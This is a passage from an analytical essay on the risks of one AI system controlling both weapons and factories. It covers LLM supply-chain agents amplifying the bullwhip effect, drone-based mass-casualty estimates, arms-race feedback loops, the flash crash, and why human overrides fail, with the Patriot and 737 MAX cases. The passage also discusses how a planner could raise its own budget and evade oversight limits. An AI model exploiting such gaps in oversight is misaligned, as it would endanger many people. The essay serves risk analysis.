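|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles used | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Missiles the depot orders | 100 | 140 | 110 |
| Sets of parts the plant orders | 100 | 260 | 20 |
| Sets of parts the component maker produces | 100 | 740 | 0 |

The depot orders 110 missiles to replace those used and another 30 to raise its stock from 300 to 330. Orders to the plant therefore rise by 40%, not 10%, and the plant raises its own stock to match. Orders to the component maker then rise by 160%, and it does the same. A week later, orders fall back, and the component maker has so many parts that it stops production. Nobody broke a rule, but a 10% increase in missile use at the front caused a 640% increase in component production, followed by a shutdown.

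Real companies have similar problems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, babies used Procter & Gamble's nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied widely, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more. The causes include forecasts like those in the missile example, ordering in large batches, changes in price, and shortages that lead buyers to order more than they need. People also forget about goods already on their way. A manager who is short of 30 units and must wait three weeks for delivery may order 30 each week and end up with 90.

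Language models make the same mistake, according to earlier experiments summarised in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026). *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that models' short-sighted ordering contributed to the bullwhip effect, and that sharing information reduced the harm.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. With the best arrangement, costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams playing under the same conditions, but results varied widely between runs. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 runs with the same setup and reached 8,644 in the worst run.

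The variation was greatest near the factory and grew over time, even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the models were creating swings of their own. Taking the most common of 100 answers for each decision did not help, so the problem was not just an occasional unlucky answer. Limiting the agents' orders to a budget did help, reducing GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Further training with experience from all four positions cut the average cost of another model, Qwen-3 4B, by 40% and its worst cost by about half. Extreme orders remained when each position had a separate model trained on that position's costs alone.

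Newer models still had trouble in a small experiment with a different game. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna in charge of four-company supply chains, some of which had a fire at the supplier. Amar measured the bullwhip effect by dividing the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. Variance is a squared measure of spread, so a ratio of 100 means that orders swing about ten times as much as demand. The ratio ranged from 7 to 25 for the retailer and from 13 to 179 for the supplier.

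A rule that passed on each order kept the ratio close to 1 everywhere, except at the supplier during the fire. The models often ordered nothing for several periods and then a large amount. Customers would barely have noticed, because every model filled at least 94% of customer orders in every game. All three models were small, and each played only three versions of customer demand in each condition. Results were also very unstable. When Amar repeated one of GPT-6 Luna's games with identical demand, the supplier's ratio rose from 8 to 134.

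Joint authority could reduce this problem, which is an argument in its favour. A single system would have a record of how many missiles the soldiers had used, instead of guessing from the depot's orders. If all three stages planned for 110 a week, the component maker would produce 200 sets of parts in the second week instead of 740. This helps only if the system uses the information well. When Long and colleagues gave their agents extra information about stocks and deliveries, the information often made the swings worse.

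When every stage of production relies on the same forecast of demand, a mistake in that forecast also does more damage. If the system mistook an exercise for an attack and expected soldiers to need 1,000 missiles a week, every stage would immediately plan for that number. An independent component maker might have questioned such a large order.

### Whether drones could kill a million people

A theoretical ability to build more weapons matters less if no realistic number of them could cause a catastrophe with a million deaths across several regions. Maas and colleagues argued this about autonomous weapons in a chapter first circulated in 2022. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones in the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, at about five million drones in 2020, with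 9.6 million a year expected by 2030.

Cost was a weaker part of the argument. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had suggested that a small drone able to kill one person might cost $100. If half the drones failed, and delivering them doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A Minuteman III nuclear missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues thought that drones would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so.

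The production figures are now badly out of date. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, far above the civilian forecast for 2030. In July 2026, the Ukrainian president said that his country alone was making ten million a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At ten million a year, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in less than two hours.

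That comparison is somewhat unfair to Janes, whose forecast was probably about larger and more expensive aircraft. A wartime president also has reasons to give a high figure. But even if Ukraine made only two million drones a year, it would make 2,000 in about nine hours.

At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones. Experience in Ukraine suggests a much higher number. Production of ten million drones a year is about 830,000 a month, and Ukraine reported roughly 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in one month in the spring. Even if drones caused all those casualties, that is about 24 drones made for each. At that rate, a million casualties would take 24 million drones, and a million deaths would take more. This estimate is rough because many drones do surveillance or attack vehicles, and because soldiers who expect an attack are harder to kill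 than unsuspecting civilians.

At the 2025 rate, the world would take 18 months to produce 24 million drones. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. At the lower of those rates, producing 24 million would take about three months. Drone production can grow faster than production of most robots because small workshops can assemble drones, though propellers and possibly chips would eventually run short.

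So the number of drones is no longer a good reason to rule out a catastrophe. Maas and colleagues accepted that one might be possible if all commercial supply chains were used to make autonomous weapons, but they thought such a change unrealistic for industrial and political reasons. Giving one system authority over both weapons and production would weaken the political obstacle, because the system could order the change itself.

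Their other doubts are still partly justified. Small drones have little range and carry little explosive, so someone would have to transport millions of them close to their targets, in several regions, past defences that would improve as the attacks went on. Ukraine's strikes also depend on trained crews. Autonomous targeting could remove the need for crews, but short-range drones would still have to be carried across oceans. A catastrophe from drones alone therefore still seems unlikely, mainly because of the difficulty of transporting them and getting them past defences.

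A system that controls factories could also kill people without using weapons. Suppose a country that exports a lot of fertiliser put such a system in charge of its chemical industry, and the system switched factories from making fertiliser to making explosives. The loss of exports could cause poor harvests in several regions, although other exporters and stored food would reduce the harm.

### The nuclear route needs no factories

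Existing nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe without any new production. According to Maas and colleagues, atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, and militaries have more recently described weapons of similar power as "low-yield". Eight attacks as deadly as the one on Hiroshima would kill more than a million people. A single modern weapon could kill hundreds of thousands.

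For a system that controls both weapons and factories, the nuclear route to catastrophe is shorter than the industrial one in almost every way. The warheads and missiles already exist, and the missiles can reach other continents without a fleet to carry them. A launch takes minutes, while an industrial build-up takes months or years and gives people many more chances to notice a problem. The system could also make the fatal mistake the first time it interprets the situation, as in the moonrise example.

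Control of factories would add little to the immediate danger from a system that could launch an existing nuclear arsenal. Removing its control of factories would therefore be a poor substitute for removing its control of nuclear weapons.

Factories matter more for a conventional war, where they determine how long the fighting can continue and how far it can spread. They could also produce more missiles to carry nuclear warheads. Making the warheads would be harder, because they need fissile material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments control closely. A system that tried to increase its arsenal could therefore add drones much more easily than nuclear weapons.

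## How the system's own actions can feed its next decisions

A country that adds thousands of drones to its arsenal gives its rivals a reason to add some too. If the system that ordered the drones counts the rivals' response as a new threat, it will order more. The system's searches and strikes also change what its sensors detect next, and an opponent's automated forces may react to those actions within seconds. Any of these loops can amplify an error, though under some conditions the error dies out.

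### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. If *x* and *y* are the levels of arms in two countries, the levels change at the rates

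*x*′ = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

*y*′ = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *m* and *n* "fatigue", meaning how much a country's existing arms hold back further spending. The "grievances" *g* and *h* are the hostility that would make each country arm even if its rival had no arms.

The race is stable if *mn* is greater than *ab*, so that fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose that *m*, *n*, *g* and *h* are all 1, that time runs in years, and that both countries start with no weapons. Each country's arsenal then grows like this:

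| Years | *a* = *b* = 0.9 | *a* = *b* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In the first race, each country's arsenal settles at 10 units. In the second, the arsenals never stop growing and eventually double about every seven years. It would be hard to tell from the early figures which race a country was in. The loop's gain, *ab*/*mn*, is 0.81 in the first race and 1.21 in the second.

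Even a stable arms race magnifies mistakes. Suppose the system in charge of the first country's arms detects a threat that does not exist, and this permanently raises *g* from 1 to 2. Its own country's arsenal then rises from 10 units and settles at about 15.3, while the rival's rises from 10 to about 14.7, even though the rival has made no mistake. If the system also had a rule to strike first once the rival passed 12 units, it would start a war over a build-up that its own error had caused.

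A system could also mistake its own activity for the enemy's. Its drones, for example, produce radar echoes and radio signals, and its sensors may count some of these as hostile. If this adds 0.2*x* to the first country's rate of arming, the effect is the same as lowering *m* from 1 to 0.8. If both countries make the mistake, *mn* falls to 0.64, which is below the 0.81 for *ab*, and the race that would have settled at 10 units now follows the right-hand column of the table. If only one country makes it, *mn* is 0.8 and the race is still unstable, but the arsenals would take about 125 years to double.

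Adding rivals can have the same effect. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. If each country has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, the arsenals of any two alone would level off. With three, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, and all three arsenals grow without limit.

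In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) study arms races in which both countries act on old figures. By their formula, the first race in the table becomes unstable once the delay passes 0.83 years, or about ten months. The two arsenals then swing in opposite directions, one country building while the other cuts back, and the swings get larger. An earlier calculation had put the limit three times as high. Tomochi and Kono also found that slow responses to a crisis made the outcome more chaotic, using an adaptation of Richardson's equations that Physics World reported on.

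This is a point in favour of automation, since a system that gathers and analyses reports faster shortens the delay. It cannot remove the delay altogether, because a new factory takes at least six months to build.

### How well the equations fit real arms races

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, as in an unstable race, and he took this as support for the model. But Smith points out that exponential growth could also come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both countries reacting to a third.

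Most later tests have not supported Richardson's model. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms-race rivals and found that in most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' spending was linked, but not in the way Richardson proposed. *Arms Races* reports that a nonlinear model, in which the leader and the follower react differently, fits seven other races better than a linear one.

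The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries went nuclear. Overall, Smith finds only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how such a loop works but are not suitable for forecasting a real race. The equations also don't include a decision to go to war.

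But Richardson's equations might describe automated systems better than they describe governments. Richardson said they showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do stop to think, and they change leaders and priorities, so their values of *a* and *m* keep changing. A system with a fixed rule for matching a rival's arsenal would keep the same *a* until somebody rewrote the rule. A language model would be less regular, although the models in Rivera and colleagues' war game did build up their forces in a pattern like an arms race.

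### Evidence that the system produces itself

A system that looks for enemies with short-range drones gets information only from the places where it sends them. Police forces have a similar problem with predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to decide where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent the records as balls in an urn, red for crimes in area A and black for crimes in area B. Each day has three steps:

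1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the only officer to the area with that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer will go to A on about 60% of days and make about 60% of the finds there. The new records will seem to confirm the old ones, and nothing in them will move the share back towards 50%. If the urn starts with only one ball of each colour, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck. Every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area will get more than 90% of the patrols.

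When the crime rates differ, the area with more crime gradually draws all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the officer will eventually go only to B. But this can take an extremely long time. If the two colours start in equal numbers and we ignore chance, the number of black balls must grow by a factor of about 31 billion before B gets 90% of the patrols. With rates this close, luck in the first few finds matters far more than the difference in crime.

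Larger differences have a quicker effect. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, in which each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. One area should have had about 57% of the patrols and another about 43%, but the first area's share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Crimes that residents report help to correct this, because they reach the police wherever the officer is. The formula in the study gives these long-run results for the same two areas:

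| Weight given to residents' reports | Patrols sent to the busier area |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% |

So even a little independent information removes much of the error. But the formula assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how many happen, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they do not. In their simulations, PredPol, a commercial program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when it received many reports from residents.

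They propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If crime rates are equal, about 90 of every 100 crimes found would be in A and 10 in B, and the software would keep about nine from each. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. The correction changes only the data that go into the forecasting program. It requires some patrols in every area, because officers can't find crimes in an area they never visit.

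Ensign and colleagues considered only policing, and a war differs from their model in several ways. Satellites and long-range radar can watch places where the system has sent no drones, and soldiers who come under fire report it, much as residents report crimes. Strikes also destroy targets, and surviving enemies move away from areas that drones search heavily. The system therefore finds fewer targets in the area it searches most, which makes it more likely to search elsewhere. However, an enemy who knew where the system was searching could put cheap decoys there to keep it searching the same area.

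The model is also unrealistically favorable in that every crime the officer finds is real. Suppose a system searches two towns with no enemy vehicles in them, and its classifier wrongly identifies 1% of civilian vehicles as military. If it checks 1,000 vehicles a day, it will report about ten false targets a day, most of them in whichever town it searches more. Discarding some of these reports would make the two towns look equally dangerous, but someone would have to check the targets to discover that both towns were harmless.

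Control of factories adds another feedback loop. The urn model has one officer, but a system that controls both weapons and factories can build more searchers. Suppose it orders one new drone for every 20 targets found, whether or not the targets are real. If an average drone finds 25 targets before it crashes or the enemy shoots it down, 100 drones lead to orders for 125 more, and the fleet grows. If an average drone finds only 15, 100 drones lead to orders for 75, and the fleet shrinks.

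### The flash crash of 2010

Arms races take years, and a system may search the wrong town for weeks before anyone notices, but when automated systems react to one another, a loop can run its course in minutes. The best-documented example occurred in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC (2010), is the official account. The CFTC regulates futures markets in the United States, and the SEC regulates share trading.

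1. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, were probably among the first buyers. They normally hold no more than three or four thousand contracts, and at 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings.
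3. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
4. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders bought from and sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.
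6. Many firms' programs for trading individual shares had meanwhile paused because of the sudden fall, and some firms withdrew from the market. With almost no buyers or sellers left, some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.
7. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40.

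The fund's program used trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers, and the proxy failed when traders passed the same contracts back and forth. If each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, the program sells another 0.09*k*, so its sales accelerate when *k* is above about 11. This condition is only rough because other people's trading also counted towards the volume. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, the same company traded partly by hand and with programs that used price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

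None of this required a computer to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together, they and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The official account relied partly on an early version of this study, so the study is not fully independent support for it. The market data company Nanex also disputes the official account of how the fund's program sold its contracts. But the central finding, that ordinary trading rules can produce a crash when they interact, does not depend on whether the fund was to blame.

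### Whether a war could escalate the same way

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned for years of a similar "flash war". *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) contains an early version of the concern. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he warns that a faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that every weapon of the same type might share the fault.

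A flash war could start even if no weapon malfunctioned. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre argued that militaries automate to react faster, and that their rivals then have to automate too, even if they doubt the quality of the machines' decisions. Neither side knows how its systems will interact with the enemy's, and the systems could escalate the fighting faster than people can intervene. Scharre expects large-scale fighting at this speed only after several decades.

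In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy cites the flash crash as a failure of secret, competing and very fast autonomous agents. He was also among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm could cause the Strategic Defense Initiative to start a nuclear war, because its lasers would have to fire within seconds. British defence scientists working on the project admitted to his group that they agreed.

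In some ways a war would be worse than a market crash. An exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, but battlefields have no such safeguard, as Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out. If one side stops alone, the other side's machines keep firing. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that without a way to halt all sides, a human in the decision loop may only delay escalation. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, while deaths in a war are irreversible.

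The market also had the advantage that a crash attracts buyers who make money by ending it, because a share worth $40 is a bargain at one cent. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the five-second pause gave such buyers time to enter orders. When a country's defences are collapsing, however, its enemies have a reason to attack.

Unlike trades in electronic markets, weapons have to travel, which slows escalation. Suppose two countries patrol a border with drones, and each side's system sends three drones for every two it sees arriving. Starting from ten drones, the response would grow to 256 after eight exchanges. If each exchange took ten seconds, this would take 80 seconds. But if the bases are 50 kilometres from the border and the drones fly at 150 kilometres an hour, each exchange takes 20 minutes and all eight take two hours and 40 minutes, so somebody would probably notice.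 Sensors that detected drones taking off would shorten this delay, and it would be much shorter between forces already within range of each other. Cyberattacks and radio jamming involve almost no travel.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the American defence research organisation CNA, makes a broader objection. It argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them, and that the real risk from the problems people usually worry about is low. This is a good reply to scenarios in which a single drone starts a war while its commanders do nothing. It is a weaker reply when one system has authority over both weapons and production, because that takes much of the larger process away from people.

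So the comparison with the flash crash is most convincing for cyberattacks and for missiles and drones already within range. A fast exchange between drones would usually end when the nearby drones ran out, with far fewer than a million deaths. It could still lead to a catastrophe if it damaged a nuclear-armed country's warning system or convinced that country's leaders that a larger attack had begun.

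### What makes these loops die out

Losses slow an arms race just as fatigue does. In the race where both countries mistook their own activity for a threat, *m* and *n* were 0.8. If each country also lost more than a tenth of its arsenal every year, both numbers would rise above 0.9 and the race would be stable again. Defense One (2015) noted that losses can also end a malfunction, because a faulty weapon stops firing once someone destroys it. But a system with factories can order replacements for everything it loses, which cancels the effect. If it also counts heavy losses as evidence of a stronger enemy, it may order more than it lost.

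A budget limits how far an error can grow, but it does not correct the error. If neither country in the unstable race could afford more than 30 units, both would reach that limit after about 14 years and stay there, with three times as many weapons as in the stable race. The limit has to come from outside the system, because a planner that can take resources from civilian supplies can raise its own budget. Limits also do not always calm a system, since the high-frequency traders started selling at 2:41 because they strictly limited their own holdings.

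Independent information, such as the residents' reports, works best as a correction to evidence that the system has produced itself. In an arms race it can correct a false estimate of the rival's forces, but two countries that know each other's arsenals exactly will still race if they react too strongly. In a fast exchange there may be no time to use it. Five seconds were enough for the market because traders already had a fair idea of what American companies were worth, but a commander who had just lost 50 drones could hardly learn in that time whether the enemy had meant to attack.

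An opponent's restraint can stop a race even if the first country's system does not change. Suppose *a* is 1.1, as in the unstable race, but the second country reduces its reaction *b* from 1.1 to 0.9. The product *ab* is then 0.99 and the race is barely stable, with each country settling at around 200 units. If *b* falls to 0.5, the first country settles at 4.7 units and the second at 3.3. Both arsenals are far smaller, but the country that showed restraint has fewer weapons than its opponent, which is hard to defend at home.

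Governments find restraint easier when they can expect it from the other side. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. It also suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. The two sides would share information about their deployed autonomous systems, so that each would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The information would help only if somebody could use it before the systems had responded to each other.

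## Why a human override can exist and still not work

Most of the failures described so far would do limited harm if somebody noticed them early and switched the system off. William Uther, who expected AI problems to resemble the sorcerer's apprentice, said that an off switch isn't hard to build and is, in most cases, a very simple solution to a machine that runs out of control.

Uther is right that the switch is easy, since a circuit breaker will stop almost any computer. But a meaningful human override means that a person can notice an error, understand it, stop the system and make the stop hold, all in time to matter. This requires six things:

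1. Somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. That person understands the problem well enough to see that the system should stop.
3. There is still time to act.
4. The person has the authority to stop the system.
5. The switch works, and the system does not start again by itself.
6. The system has a safe state to stop in.

If each of these six conditions held independently in 90% of emergencies, all six would hold in only 53%. They are not independent, because a shortage of time also makes a problem harder to notice and understand. The figure could therefore be higher than 53%, but the failures would cluster in the fastest emergencies.

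Designers can easily overlook the need for a safe state. A lathe is safe once it stops, but it is dangerous to shut down an aircraft in flight or a country's air defences during an attack.

### Three seconds for each decision

Suppose a system makes 1,200 decisions an hour about possible targets, and one supervisor must approve or reject each of them. The supervisor has three seconds per decision. If a proper check takes two minutes, one person can check only 30 decisions an hour, so the job needs 40 people on duty at once.

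The supervisor could instead check a random sample of 30 decisions an hour, or 2.5% of the total. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the system makes 12 mistakes an hour. The supervisor finds one every three hours and 20 minutes on average, and in that time the system makes about 40.

It would be better for the system to refer the 30 decisions it rates as least certain. If half the mistakes were among them, the supervisor could catch six an hour. The other six would be wrong decisions that the system had rated as highly certain, as with the moon after several sweeps of the radar.

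Stopping the system also takes time. An override prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

If a system makes 20 decisions a minute and its supervisor needs five minutes to get from the first sign of trouble to the switch, it will make another 100 decisions before the supervisor can stop it. Staff can cancel factory orders the next morning, but they can't call back missiles that have already been launched.

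### Early warnings about fast machines and idle operators

A working override can still fail if people react too slowly to use it in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people may be able to criticise a machine's decisions in theory, but only long after the criticism could make a difference.

Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles may work perfectly but the patient can't stand because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. Similarly, a supervisor with a perfect switch but no timely information doesn't know when to use it. Even when the right command exists, the supervisor may not find it in time to prevent a disaster.

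Wiener also describes a slow failure, in which a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity and unsold bottles bankrupt its owner before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. If one system controlled both weapons and factories, its weapons might act before anyone could respond, while a production mistake might go unnoticed for months because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

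Wiener advised people who cannot interfere with a machine to make sure that its purpose is what they really want. The example of the planner and civilian supplies showed that this is difficult.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at what automation leaves for people to do. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. These tasks are harder than they sound:

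- Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour without losing concentration.
- An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
- Automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.
- Operators who never control the process by hand lose the skill.
- Someone who takes over suddenly knows little about the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it.

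A person checking a computer's decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. That person has no good standard for deciding which decisions to accept.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, although the computer was warning them of it among many other alerts. Automation had made stalls so rare that pilots had little experience of them.

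Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them regular practice on simulators. Both would help operators keep their skills, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. In her view, if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

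### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each person had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. For most of the aircraft, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

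People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so these figures measure how much people listened to the AI, not how often it misled them.

A later study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves:

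| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but that description can also lead people to accept a mistake. The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because they may include people who were confident in their own answers.

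The cadets did better, and training may be the reason, although the study did not test this directly. The public had answered the survey three years earlier, and the cadets already knew more about AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is probably "not representative of the average military right now".

If the cadets' rate of 8.3% applied to the system that makes 12 mistakes an hour, about one mistake an hour would get past the supervisor, or about two at the public's rate. Real supervisors would probably do worse, because participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice and had more than six seconds to look at each aircraft, rather than three. The experiment also couldn't measure how often people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

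More time does not always solve the problem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Post Office managers had years to investigate but found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was wrong. Mistakes in a production system could go uncorrected for a similar reason, even if each order waited a month for approval.

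### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an army psychologist. Patriot fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where there was much more it could misidentify.

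During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, Patriot misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Tornado's radio identification system had also failed. The Patriot crew fired, and both airmen died.

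An American investigation concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado jet had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The human override therefore failed even though the crew was in charge and did what the army had taught it to do.

Commanders then tried to add a safeguard. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. By Hawley's account, this is how the second shootdown happened:

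1. Radio interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant them to prepare, not to fire.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode. He either did not know this or forgot it in the rush.
4. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.
5. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and destroyed it.

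The pilot died. The standby setting was a working override, but the officer did not realise that releasing it had the same effect as an order to fire. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had acted as the army had trained them to.

In other respects Patriot did well. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its defended areas and probably destroyed them all. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same period, so two mistakes is an error rate of only 0.005%. Yet two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged in these incidents were friendly aircraft. As with missile warnings, even a very low error rate can mean that false alarms make up a large share of the few cases that lead to action.

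The board found that the army had trained operators to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack. It recommended giving operators more control. The army has since taught crews to question what the system reports, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially in situations the crews had not practised. He also thought officials tended to regard a system as under human control if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

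### The Boeing program that kept restarting

The effect of an override also has to last. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could counter a faulty automatic action, but the action would happen again seconds later.

The cause was MCAS, a program that Boeing added to help prevent stalls. In effect, it followed a single rule: if the nose is too high, the wing flaps are up and the autopilot is off, then adjust the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor failed, the sequence was:

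1. The sensor reported that the nose was much too high.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. The pilot used a switch on the control column to bring the nose up again, which also interrupted MCAS.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, the sensor was still giving the same false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In an invented example, MCAS lowers the nose by 2.5 units each time and the pilot raises it by only 2. After ten rounds, the aircraft is 5 units out of balance, even though the pilot responded every time.

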